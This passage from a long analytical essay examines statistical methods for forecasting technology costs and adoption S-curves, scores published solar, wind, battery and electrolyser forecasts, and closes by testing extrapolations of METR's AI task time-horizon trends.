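where s is the spread of drifts in the group, K the volatility and m the number of yearly changes. Here the weight is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.002), or 44%, and the combined drift is −0.10. The forecast cost in ten years is then 37% of today's, compared with 22% from the technology's own record and 55% from the group average.

The table shows how much this reduces the expected error of a ten-year forecast, assuming independent shocks.

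| Yearly changes in own record | Weight on own record | Squared error, own record only | Squared error with shrinkage | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 21% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 10% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 40 | 86% | 0.125 | 0.122 | 1% |

Future shocks add 0.10 to the squared error in every row, however many other technologies the forecaster uses. Even knowing the group's average drift exactly would help only as much as K²/s² extra years of the technology's own data, which is about six years here. If the group's drifts had a spread of 0.02 instead of 0.04, it would help as much as 25 extra years. A small group of very similar technologies can therefore be more useful than a large, varied one.

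Choosing the wrong group can cause large forecast errors. Suppose a technology has a true drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, like that of transistors. The formula would give the technology's five-year record a weight of only 12% and estimate its drift at −0.11. The ten-year forecast would then be almost 50 times too high.

Related technologies also supply less information than the same number of independent ones. If every pair in a group of N technologies has a correlation of c, their average is as precise as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent technologies. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 technologies are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and 120 to about nine. That may be enough to estimate an average drift, but it is weak evidence of how often rare events happen, such as a trend breaking down.

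### Why early data hide the ceiling

Pooling matters even more for forecasts of adoption, because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where it will level off. In the simplest S-curve, the symmetrical logistic curve, adoption Y grows at the rate

growth rate = k(1 − Y/L)

where L is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. When adoption reaches 5% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 5% of its initial rate. If k is 0.30, it has dropped to 0.285, which is almost impossible to notice when the yearly figures stray from the curve by 10%. A curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint 2.3 years later would look nearly identical so far.

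This explains why estimates of the ceiling are uncertain. Wagenvoort found that they are also usually too low. In 10,000 simulated 50-year histories, a curve fitted to data up to 5% adoption typically put the ceiling at 40% of its true value and the midpoint three years too early. The forecasts followed the true path until about 20% adoption, then levelled off too soon. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

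Those results come from a fitting method that suited the noise in the simulated data. Non-linear least squares on the adoption figures themselves, a standard method that didn't suit the noise, gave a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. This is probably because a few weak years at the end of a record look like the start of levelling off, which implies a definite, low ceiling. A few strong years fit almost any high ceiling, so the estimate can be enormous. The median would then be too low even though the average is too high.

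Adding more data from the early phase does little to fix this. In the simulated histories, ten years before the 5% point, adoption was only about 0.3% of the ceiling and growth had slowed by just 0.3%. Earlier years contain even less information about the ceiling. Wagenvoort found that 100 observations ending at 5% adoption gave less scattered estimates than 50 but did not remove the bias, whereas 50 observations reaching 20% adoption provided new information.

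*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) goes further, arguing that forecasters need data from beyond the halfway point to determine how fast a technology spreads. That claim seems too strong if the noise is moderate. In Wagenvoort's simulations, estimates of the initial growth rate were nearly unbiased from the start, and the main difficulty was estimating the ceiling and the midpoint.

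Forecasters can try to correct the bias without using other technologies. Wagenvoort simulated many histories with the estimated growth rate and noise, measured how far their fitted ceilings fell short, and scaled up the original estimate to match. This worked on simulated data with moderate noise but less well when the noise doubled. For solar capacity, where the estimated noise was five times the moderate level, the corrected curve rises from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030. That is growth of about 30% a year, roughly the current rate, so the correction mostly postpones the slowdown until after 2030.

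### One curve for 120 technologies

Wagenvoort and colleagues looked for help in the histories of 120 technologies that had already levelled off or nearly done so. They used the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which adds a shape constant β to the logistic formula:

growth rate = k(1 − (Y/L)^β)

With β = 1, this is the logistic curve. They chose β = 2/3 for every technology, which makes growth start to slow earlier, as the table shows.

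| Adoption, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate as a share of k, logistic | Growth rate as a share of k, β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |

The Gompertz curve, the other common choice, has a percentage growth rate that starts very high and falls continuously, so it has no period of steady early growth. Yearly additions peak when the total reaches 37% of the ceiling on a Gompertz curve, 46% on the curve with β = 2/3 and 50% on a logistic curve.

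After the researchers rescaled each technology to the same ceiling, speed and starting date, the curve with β = 2/3 explained 93% of the variation in the 120 records. They describe the shape as remarkably universal. But they rescaled using complete records and included only technologies that showed both an early rise and a levelling off. A good match in hindsight was therefore likely, and it gives little evidence of how well anyone could have forecast the ceiling.

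The curve's shape can also depend on what people measure. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that technologies do not spread along logistic curves once the data include how intensively people use them. This doesn't contradict an asymmetrical curve, but it is a reason to be cautious about calling any one shape universal.

The case for using one β for all technologies is stronger. When Wagenvoort estimated β separately for each technology, the values varied about as much as they would by chance if every technology had the same β. Even if the true values differ a little, forecasts were better calibrated with one β estimated from 120 technologies than with separate values, each estimated from a single short record.

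Averaging the histories themselves is riskier. Wagenvoort showed that the average of many logistic curves with different speeds and dates can look like a Gompertz curve, although none of the technologies follows one.

### How accurate were the early forecasts?

The forecasting method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior and updates it with the technology's own record. A computer tries many combinations of ceiling, growth rate, midpoint and noise, and favours those that are plausible under the prior and fit the record well. It keeps 10,000 combinations and simulates a future path from each, with new random shocks. The median path is the point forecast, and the spread of the paths gives the probabilities.

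Wagenvoort ran hindcasts from the points where each technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its eventual ceiling. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough data for a forecast from 5%. The next table gives the typical error of those early forecasts as a factor, calculated from the median logarithmic errors in the thesis. A factor of 2 means the forecast was half or double the actual figure.

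| Adoption level being forecast | β = 2/3 | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

According to the abstracts of the thesis chapter and the later paper, forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from 5% adoption. The thesis's figures don't support this beyond the first few years of growth. The discrepancy seems to come from treating a logarithmic error of 1 as an error of 100%, when it is a factor of 2.7. Half of the technologies had larger errors than the table shows.

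A factor of 2.7 is still respectable for forecasts that sometimes reached a century ahead. The method also removed most of the downward bias of ordinary curve fitting. Across all horizons, the median forecast from 5% adoption was about 7% too low with β = 2/3 and 2% too low with the logistic curve. Gompertz forecasts were good at short horizons but much too low at longer ones.

None of the curves fully described real adoption. Wagenvoort generated artificial technologies that followed the β = 2/3 curve exactly and forecast them in the same way. Beyond about 15% adoption, the errors for real technologies were larger than nearly all of those for artificial ones. One reason may be that forecasts from 5% adoption typically put the initial growth rate about a quarter below the value estimated from the full record.

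These hindcasts were only partly out of sample. Each forecast used only the technology's earlier data to estimate its ceiling and speed, but the researchers chose β and the persistence of the noise using all 120 full histories. With that many histories, a technology's later data can't have influenced its own forecast much. A stricter test would set every shared constant using, say, technologies that matured before 1980 and forecast only later ones.

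That would also show whether old technologies are a good guide to new ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) found that adoption lags shrank from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. A prior for speed based on railways and canals could therefore be badly out of date. Wagenvoort's method avoids much of this problem by using a very broad prior for the growth rate, so the technology's own record largely determines the estimate.

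### Widening the forecast range

The original forecast ranges were too narrow, especially at the top, because technologies outgrew them too often. For forecasts from 5% adoption, the stated probabilities were wrong by up to 30 percentage points. Wagenvoort therefore stretched the ranges while leaving the median forecast unchanged:

- above the median, new value = median × (old value / median)^w
- below the median, new value = median × (old value / median)^√w

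Wagenvoort used the hindcasts to set the exponent w, choosing the value for each starting point that brought the stated probabilities closest to the observed frequencies. The best values were 1.93 at 5% adoption, 2.72 at 10%, 3.58 at 25% and 1.73 at 50%. With these exponents, an upper limit of twice the median forecast becomes 3.8 times the median at 5% adoption and 12 times at 25%.

For forecasts made from 5% adoption, widening reduced the largest gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 30 to 14 percentage points. With only 68 technologies, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. However, the confidence bands in these tests assume that the technologies are independent, so they probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

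Fitting the exponent w to the same hindcasts used to test it could have made the results look better than they were. Wagenvoort checked this by leaving out one technology at a time, choosing w from the others and applying it to the one left out. The calibration hardly changed. For the artificial technologies that followed the curve exactly, the best exponent was only about 1.1, so most of the widening makes up for real technologies' departures from the model.

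The clearest benefit of the 120 records is probably that they showed the method's ranges were too narrow, and by how much. A forecaster with only one unfinished S-curve could not have discovered this.

### How much depends on the prior

The same simple prior for the ceiling applies to every technology at every stage. Its most likely value is 36 times current adoption, and its median is about 60 times. This strongly favours further growth, which helps offset the tendency of early data to suggest too low a ceiling.

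The rule suits some stages much better than others. The true ceiling is 20 times current adoption at the 5% point, 10 times at 10%, and 4 times at 25%. This may explain why hindcasts of the final level were more accurate from 5% adoption than from 10% or 25%, even though the later forecasts used more data. Wagenvoort suspects that the broad prior for the ceiling also contributed.

When Wagenvoort used a different prior for each stage of adoption, errors near the ceiling fell substantially. But in practice forecasters don't know the stage, because it depends on the unknown ceiling. Narrow priors centred near the true values also improved the forecasts overall, but forecasts were much worse for technologies that didn't fit those priors. With data from only the first 1% of adoption, the prior largely determines the forecast.

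Solar power appears to be close to that situation. Without any solar data, the rule puts current adoption at about 1.7% of the ceiling. Adding 50 years of solar data raised the median estimate only to 2.2% (90% range: 0.3% to 14%), because solar growth is still almost exponential. For wind, where growth has begun to slow, the estimate moved to 43%.

This matters because the solar forecast for 2050 depends mostly on the estimated ceiling. Solar supplied about 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh) of useful energy in 2024, so an adoption level of 2.2% implies a ceiling of about 86 PWh. The thesis's median forecast for 2050 is about 80 PWh. A different but equally reasonable prior could change that forecast substantially.

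Forecasters can get around this problem by assuming a ceiling and working out what would follow. In the International Energy Agency's net-zero pathway, solar capacity grows from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 24.2 in 2050. Wagenvoort found that solar would probably miss the pathway's milestones if its ceiling was below 25 terawatts and reach them early if it was higher. Because the assumption about the ceiling is explicit, engineers and economists can debate it.

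### Forecasts for solar, wind and nuclear power

The thesis gives a 90% range of 13 to 470 PWh for solar in 2050. The August 2026 paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues narrows this to 18 to 290 PWh, with a slightly higher median of about 85. Its abstract doesn't explain the change, but the researchers seem to have reduced the widening. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the median to the upper limit shrank by 31% and the distance to the lower limit by 15%. Cutting w by 31% would shrink the lower distance by 17%, very close to the observed 15%. The range for wind stayed at 4 to 17 PWh, as it would if only the exponent for the earliest stage had changed. New data or a different prior could also have contributed.

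If that explanation is right, changing one adjustment lowered the upper limit by 180 PWh, almost six times the world's electricity generation in 2024. The range is therefore itself quite uncertain.

The forecast also doesn't account for how much energy people might want. Its median for 2050 is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, so in the upper half of the range, solar alone would supply more than that. Wagenvoort considered forecasting solar's share of energy instead, or letting the ceiling grow with demand, but kept a fixed ceiling for consistency with the other technologies. Wagenvoort reasoned that total energy use grows by only about 2% a year, compared with 30% for solar. That is a good reason to ignore the market's growth but a weaker reason to ignore its size, which is probably a better guide to solar's ceiling than the histories of canals and mobile phones.

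Wagenvoort also ran 15-year hindcasts for solar and wind, using energy produced and shares of electricity. These can test whether the method would have predicted recent growth, but not whether its predicted ceilings are right, because neither technology has reached one.

Wagenvoort uses nuclear power, which has levelled off, as an example of disruption from outside. A forecaster who fitted a curve before the slowdown would have seen no sign of it in the adoption record and would have expected growth to continue. Records of other technologies could have justified a wider forecast range by showing that such interruptions happen, but not that nuclear power was about to suffer one. The method also has no way to include a new regulation or a change in public opinion.

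### Stories of inevitability

People can misread even a well-fitted curve. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that the main problem with S-curves is usually how people interpret them. Forecasters are especially likely to fit curves overconfidently to young technologies, and they often treat total stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. On an S-curve, yearly additions start to fall around the halfway point while the total is still rising, so a chart of sales can suggest decline when a chart of ownership shows growth.

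Wagenvoort's collection records 42 technologies as shares and 78 as absolute amounts. Wagenvoort found no significant difference between the two groups in growth rates or in how well the curve fitted. The shares reached their midpoints sooner after the start of the record, probably because those records contain less data from the earliest phase. The similar growth rates and fits support pooling shares with amounts, but they don't justify switching between them for a single technology.

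Tankwa also argues that S-curves are empirical regularities, not causes or universal laws, and that careless use can turn contested political processes into "stories of inevitability". Wagenvoort and colleagues partly agree, saying that their forecasts can't show what a policy change would do. But they also describe their work as a validated way to forecast any technology that follows an S-curve, and forecasters don't yet know whether a young technology will follow one.

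The hindcasts include only technologies that completed an S-curve, so they can't show how often forecast ranges will be right for young technologies, some of which will fail. Suppose 60 of 100 young technologies complete an S-curve and the other 40 fade away. If 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated for the first group, they will contain 54 of its 60 outcomes. If they miss all 40 of the others, they will be right for only 54 of the 100.

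## How did forecasts published in advance turn out?

The few published forecasts whose target dates have passed have mostly done well. Solar modules in 2023 cost a little less than Farmer and Lafond's central forecast. Electricity from household solar panels probably cost more than Nagy and colleagues projected, though not by a surprising amount. Of the four clean technologies in a 2022 set of forecasts, only electrolysers seem to have moved in the wrong direction. But these outcomes are too few and too closely related to show whether the forecasters' probabilities are right.

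A forecast published in advance is stronger evidence than a hindcast because the forecaster can't adjust anything after seeing the result. Farmer and Lafond chose their autocorrelation of 0.63 because it matched past errors, and they dropped 13 technologies after looking at complete records. Once they had published a solar forecast for 2030, they could no longer change those choices.

Even forecasts published in advance are a somewhat biased sample, because people choose which technologies to forecast and tend to remember the forecasts that came true. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) mentions a forecast from 2010 that used Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020. It was far more accurate than the official projections of the time. Without a list of every similar forecast from 2010, it is hard to say how much of that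 accuracy was luck.

There are few such forecasts because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check, and researchers began attaching tested error ranges to them only in the 2010s. Checking a forecast also requires someone to keep measuring the same thing. Solar panel cost records continue because governments and investors want them, but many of the chemical records in the Santa Fe database have stopped. Way and colleagues chose solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers partly because all four had strong trends and good public data. That choice makes their forecasts easier to score but favours technologies that were already doing well.

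### Solar modules since 2013

Farmer and Lafond started from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and assumed a drift of −0.10. They published the forecast in 2015, so two of its years had already passed. The variance of the logarithm of the price after τ years is

K² · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With a volatility K of 0.15, an estimation window m of 33 yearly changes and an autocorrelation θ of 0.63, the standard deviation is 0.73 after ten years and 0.77 after eleven. The table gives the resulting forecasts in 2013 dollars per watt.

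| Year | Median forecast | Middle 50% of the forecast | 95% range | Actual price | Forecast chance of a price this low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.32 to $0.64 | $0.16 to $1.27 | $0.35 | 31% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.18 to $0.49 | $0.07 to $1.26 | $0.23 | 36% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.07 to $0.30 | $0.02 to $1.13 | Not yet known | |

The 2019 price comes from Our World in Data, which gives $0.38 before the adjustment to 2013 dollars. For 2023, Baumgärtner and Farmer put modules at about $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or 23 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, so the median forecast was about 29% too high. For 2024, the median forecast was 27 cents, with a 95% range of 6 cents to $1.24.

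Two simpler forecasts would have done much worse. A forecaster who distrusted the trend and assumed that prices would stay at their 2013 level would have predicted a 2023 price 3.5 times higher than the actual one. A forecaster who extended only the steep trend of the five years to 2013 would have predicted less than 5 cents, about a fifth of the actual price. The 33-year record helped because those five unusual years were only a small part of it.

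Farmer and Lafond also estimated when solar modules might become cheaper than an imaginary rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and, like coal, had no cost trend. They gave modules an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. If the rival's cost had stayed exactly constant, modules would have become cheaper in 2023. They had forecast a probability of about 45% for this.

The score depends on which price counts as the actual one. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that Chinese modules are about six times cheaper than modules in protected markets such as Japan. If those two prices were equally far from the average of 23 cents on a log scale, the Chinese price would be at about the 6th percentile of the 2023 forecast and the Japanese price at about the 81st. Both would be inside the 95% range, but the forecast would look far too cautious when compared with the Chinese price and too optimistic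 when compared with the Japanese one.

Prices can also fall below costs for a while when manufacturers have built too many factories. If the 2023 price was a fifth below what modules cost to make, the cost was about 29 cents, almost exactly the median forecast.

### Electricity from household panels

The forecast by Nagy and colleagues is harder to score because it was for the cost of electricity, not equipment. They extrapolated from a 1977–2009 record of household solar costs and projected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents).

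Nagy and colleagues calculated these ranges from the typical size of past errors, which makes them narrower than 95% ranges, so an outcome outside them would not be unusual. If the errors followed a bell curve, ranges built this way would contain only about half of the outcomes.

The cost of solar electricity depends on more than the cost of the system. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's notation, slightly simplified, it is

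cost per kilowatt-hour = investment × (C + γ) / Y

where investment is the cost of each kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of it that the owner must pay back each year, including interest, γ is the yearly cost of maintenance as a share of investment, and Y is the number of kilowatt-hours that a kilowatt of panels produces in a year.

Their averages across countries for 2022 were an investment of $985, a C of 8%, a γ of 1% and a Y of about 1,200, which together give 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The national electricity costs averaged more, 9.7 cents, since an average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages. Nagy and colleagues wrote that electricity from industrial-scale systems cost about two thirds as much as electricity from household ones. If the national figures mostly describe large systems and that ratio still held, household solar electricity cost roughly 11 to 15 cents in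 2022.

The projection also needs adjusting for inflation. If it was in 2009 dollars, the central figure for 2020 is about 7 cents in 2020 dollars, with a range of about 4 to 14. So household electricity in an average country probably cost one and a half to two times the central projection, close to the top of the range. This estimate is rough because it uses costs from two years after the target date, and the gap between household and large systems may have changed since 2013.

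A forecast's accuracy could be quite different for a particular country. A system that costs $1,000 per kilowatt produces electricity for about 3 cents a kilowatt-hour in a very sunny place where the owner can borrow cheaply, but for about 24 cents where sunshine is poor and borrowing is expensive. That difference is wider than the whole range that Nagy and colleagues gave for 2020. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that only about a quarter of the variation in solar electricity costs between countries came from investment costs, while another quarter came from the cost of capital and half from how much electricity the panels produced.

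The central projection for 2030, 2 cents in 2009 dollars, looks too optimistic, but the actual cost may well end up within the projected range. To reach 2 cents, household costs would have to fall by 17 to 20% a year from the 2022 estimate. If they fall by 12% a year, as solar investment costs have done, they will reach 4 to 5 cents in 2020 dollars. That is about twice the central projection but well below the top of the range, which is about 13 cents in 2020 dollars.

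Another forecaster erred in the opposite direction. According to *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam, 2020), solar power in 2020 cost less than half of what Naam had forecast in 2011, and less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010. Naam's forecast had been among the most optimistic of its time. The conflict with the household result would mostly disappear if Naam's prices came from large solar farms in sunny places.

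### Solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers since 2020

Way and colleagues applied the tested version of Wright's law to all four technologies, using data up to 2020. To produce a range of forecasts, they repeatedly drew a possible slope for the experience curve and added random shocks for each year. A working paper with the same title (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) is dated 14 September 2021, so costs from 2022 onward are a fair test.

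The forecasts depend on production. Way and colleagues described three futures: a fast transition that replaces most fossil fuels within about 20 years, a slow one, and one in which the energy system barely changes. In the fast transition, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. If solar electricity costs $50 because the world built much less solar than the fast transition assumes, that forecast won't have failed. Testing it properly requires putting actual production into the formula and comparing the predicted costs with the actual ones.

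In the most direct published assessment, Baumgärtner and Farmer write that the method has so far predicted renewable costs well, with forecasts "typically within 95% confidence intervals". They cite a paper by Way and colleagues, of which Farmer is also an author. That paper compares actual costs with hindcasts, which were reasonably accurate for solar, wind and batteries and less accurate for electrolysers. The hindcasts don't show how the forecasts published in 2021 and 2022 turned out.

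For solar, the evidence since then is encouraging. Modules have kept getting cheaper, and Baumgärtner and Farmer found that a simple experience curve like the one Way and colleagues used performs about as well as their own more detailed model. Their Wright's law median for 2050 is $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $9 at the centre of Way and colleagues' range for the fast transition, so several more years of data have not changed the forecast much.

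Changes in interest rates make these forecasts harder to judge. Way and colleagues forecast the overall cost of electricity, partly because its history includes trends in financing, which are hard to forecast separately. The yearly cost of repaying investors fell by about 1% a year in most countries between the 1990s and 2020, but interest rates rose sharply from 2022. On a 25-year loan, an increase from 5% to 7% raises the yearly payment by about a fifth. Solar or wind electricity could therefore have cost more than forecast even if the costs of panels and turbines had followed their trends exactly.

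A more basic problem for the forecast is that it is unclear whether wind costs have a floor. Way and colleagues fitted one experience curve to the total cost of wind power. They assumed no floor because they knew of no evidence for one and costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors energy modellers set. Baumgärtner and Farmer's breakdown of wind costs implies a floor, and they say that their wind forecast differs materially from those of simpler experience curves. It will take years to tell which approach forecasts better, because a floor would slow the fall in costs only gradually.

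Wind turbine prices also vary by country, and Chinese turbines now cost about a third as much as Western ones. At the long-run decline of 4% a year, prices would take about 27 years to fall that far, so a forecast of a single global price could be badly wrong for buyers in both China and the West.

Several technologies became more expensive soon after the forecasts. Way and colleagues noted in 2022 that material shortages were already raising solar costs, and they argued that their forecast ranges allowed for such episodes because the historical data included similar ones. A trend forecast should withstand temporary increases like the one in battery packs, which became more expensive in 2022, when lithium was scarce, but by 2024 cost less than in 2020.

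The central forecast for electrolysers looks worse, because it was for costs to fall as production grew, but outside China electrolysers were more expensive in 2023 than in 2020. The increase may still lie within the forecast range, since Way and colleagues had a short, volatile record for electrolysers and gave them by far the widest ranges of the four technologies. Even so, it shows that a central forecast based on such a record is of little use.

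The clearest miss in the paper was for natural gas, which wasn't expected to follow Wright's law. The forecast came from a model in which the price fluctuates around a constant average, fitted to data from 1985 to 2021. Its 95% range for an average of American and European prices in 2022 was about $3 to $9 per million British thermal units. Russia then cut supplies to Europe, and the average rose far above the top of that range. The nearly four decades of data used to fit the model contained no shock of that size.

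Way and colleagues assumed that the cost of nuclear power would stay close to $90 per megawatt-hour, although the historical data implied that it rises by about 15% with each doubling of cumulative production. They overrode the data because they wanted to be as optimistic as possible about nuclear power. If that forecast turns out to be wrong, we will learn little about their statistical method from the error.

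In the paper's best-known result, Way and colleagues estimated about an 80% chance that a fast transition would cost less than keeping the present energy system. Nobody will ever be able to check this directly, because at most one of those futures will happen and the cost of the other will always be an estimate. Some critics object to comparing technologies by the average cost of their electricity, since this ignores that solar and wind produce power only some of the time. Way and colleagues addressed this by adding the costs of storage and larger grids, but that makes the final result depend on many assumptions besides the tested cost forecasts.

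### Compared with energy models

The forecasts look much better beside those from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and inform international climate reports. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how quickly solar investment costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, so even a projection of 6% would have put the 2020 cost at 2.7 times its actual level. The modellers call these projections rather than forecasts, but all of them underestimated how quickly costs would fall.

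Way and colleagues blame limits that modellers built in, such as cost floors and caps on how quickly solar power could grow. Baumgärtner and Farmer examined a newer set of about 570 projections from 13 models. For solar, 85% put costs in 2040 above the pair's own median forecast, and several assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Many also had the simpler problem of starting from an outdated cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting costs and found that most of the projections then agreed well with their median forecast.

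Recent cost data alone would have made solar forecasts much more accurate. If a model starts with solar at twice its true cost, its forecasts for decades later will probably still be wrong by a factor of about two, even if it has the right rate of improvement. pv magazine reports that current prices already match about half of a collection of cost projections for 2050.

Even estimates of the current cost differ between sources. The same article gives about $500 per kilowatt for large solar projects in 2023, while Baumgärtner and Farmer's average for 2022 was $985. Their average weights every country equally, so countries that build few solar farms count as much as China. A forecast that matches one of these figures could be off by about a factor of two when judged against the other.

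### What a few outcomes can show

If 95% ranges are well calibrated, four independent outcomes will all fall inside them about 81% of the time. If the ranges contain only 80% of outcomes, all four will still fall inside about 41% of the time. It would take 14 independent outcomes, all inside their ranges, to rule out 80% coverage at the 5% significance level.

The outcomes for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers are far from independent, because Chinese manufacturing and government subsidies affect all four. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the four would provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent outcomes. In 2017, Lafond and colleagues made another forecast of solar module prices, but scoring it would mostly repeat the test of Farmer and Lafond's forecast.

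Checking the same forecast again each year also adds little evidence. The module price in 2024 reflects all the shocks up to 2023 and only one year of new ones, so a forecast that was close in one year is very likely to be close in the next.

We also can't tell from the 2023 module price whether the forecast's range was too wide. If the stated range was right, the price had a 27% chance of landing as close to the median as it did. If the range should have been half as wide, the chance was about 51%. This slightly favours a narrower range, but one price is far too little evidence for changing it. A single outcome can be stronger evidence against a forecast than for it, as with the gas price, because a well-calibrated forecaster should almost never miss by that much.

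Some forecasts will take much longer to test. Wagenvoort and colleagues gave a 90% range for solar generation in 2050, but it is so wide that even an outcome inside it will be only weak evidence that the range was well calibrated.

Updating Farmer and Lafond's cost records would be a faster way to get more tests. They fixed their rule in 2015, and many of the records stop years or decades before that. Anyone who updated the records could apply the rule from the last year of each original record and compare the forecasts with the new figures. A fair test would keep the constants unchanged and include the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped. The results would cover chemicals, food and consumer goods as well as energy.

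## Do AI capability trends behave the same way?

AI capabilities have also grown roughly exponentially, but their trends are harder to extrapolate than those of technology costs. The best-known record covers only seven years, and its maintainers changed the underlying test twice in 2026. In March 2025, a forecaster would have done much better with only the latest data than with the whole record, but eight months later the reverse was true.

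Many cost records have a natural unit, such as the kilowatt-hour, but nobody can say whether a model that scores 80% on an exam is twice as capable as one that scores 40%, or ten times. Also, once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can't rise much further, so researchers have to write a harder exam and start a new record.

### A measure in human hours

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, gets around part of this problem by measuring a task's difficulty in human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays specialists to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to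 the results, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and b = 1, the model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. The tasks cover a narrow range of work, mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

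### Forecasting the horizon for November 2026

In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Twenty months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months.

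A seven-month doubling time would have given 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, and a four-month doubling time 2^(20/4), or 32 hours. The forecast from the longer history was too low by a factor of almost four, while the forecast from the recent rate was only about 20% too high.

Old data look more useful in AI when the same exercise starts from a later point. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours. Soon afterwards, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods in the record. The table compares all five forecasts with the 27 hours.

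| Starting point | Records used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast divided by 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 1 hour | 2019 onward | 7 months | 7 hours | 0.3 |
| March 2025, 1 hour | 2024 only | 4 months | 32 hours | 1.2 |
| November 2025, 5.3 hours | 2019 onward | 6.5 months | 19 hours | 0.7 |
| November 2025, 5.3 hours | 2023 onward | 4.3 months | 37 hours | 1.4 |
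| November 2025, 5.3 hours | 2024 onward | 2.9 months | 93 hours | 3.4 |

The shortest record gives by far the worst forecast from the later date. The horizon for Opus 4.5 is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 12 hours, but the shortest record would give a forecast of 49 hours even starting from the low end of that interval.

Progress probably sped up around 2024, so the oldest data reflect a slower trend, but the fastest pace didn't last. Pesaran and Pick recommend averaging forecasts over several windows when a trend may have changed. Doing this on a logarithmic scale gives 15 hours from the first date and 40 from the second. Neither is the best forecast available, but both are within a factor of two.

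Being wrong by a factor of almost four after 20 months is less surprising than it sounds. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. If their straight-line relationship between speed and volatility held for something that doubles every seven months, which is faster than any of their 53 technologies, a 20-month forecast from six years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of nearly four. Measured in time, the actual error was about 13 months, because the old trend would have reached 27 hours in December 2027.

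Extrapolating from March 2025 with METR's confidence interval for the long-run doubling time, 162 to 223 days, would have given a forecast of only 7 to 14 hours. That interval covers uncertainty about the past trend but not a change of pace, so using it as a forecast range would have been badly overconfident.

### When the test changes

The January 2026 update shows how much a time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

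These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which is enough to double a forecast for 20 months ahead. The estimate since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

Even the larger task set soon became too easy, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November version added much longer and more open-ended tasks. If that switch moved horizons by as much as the January switch moved GPT-5's, 27 hours on the new tasks could correspond to 17 to 42 hours on the old ones. Of the forecasts made in November 2025, the one based on the whole record would be best if the figure were 17 hours, and the one based on data from 2023 onward would be best if it were 42.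 The seven-hour forecast from March 2025 would be too low in either case.

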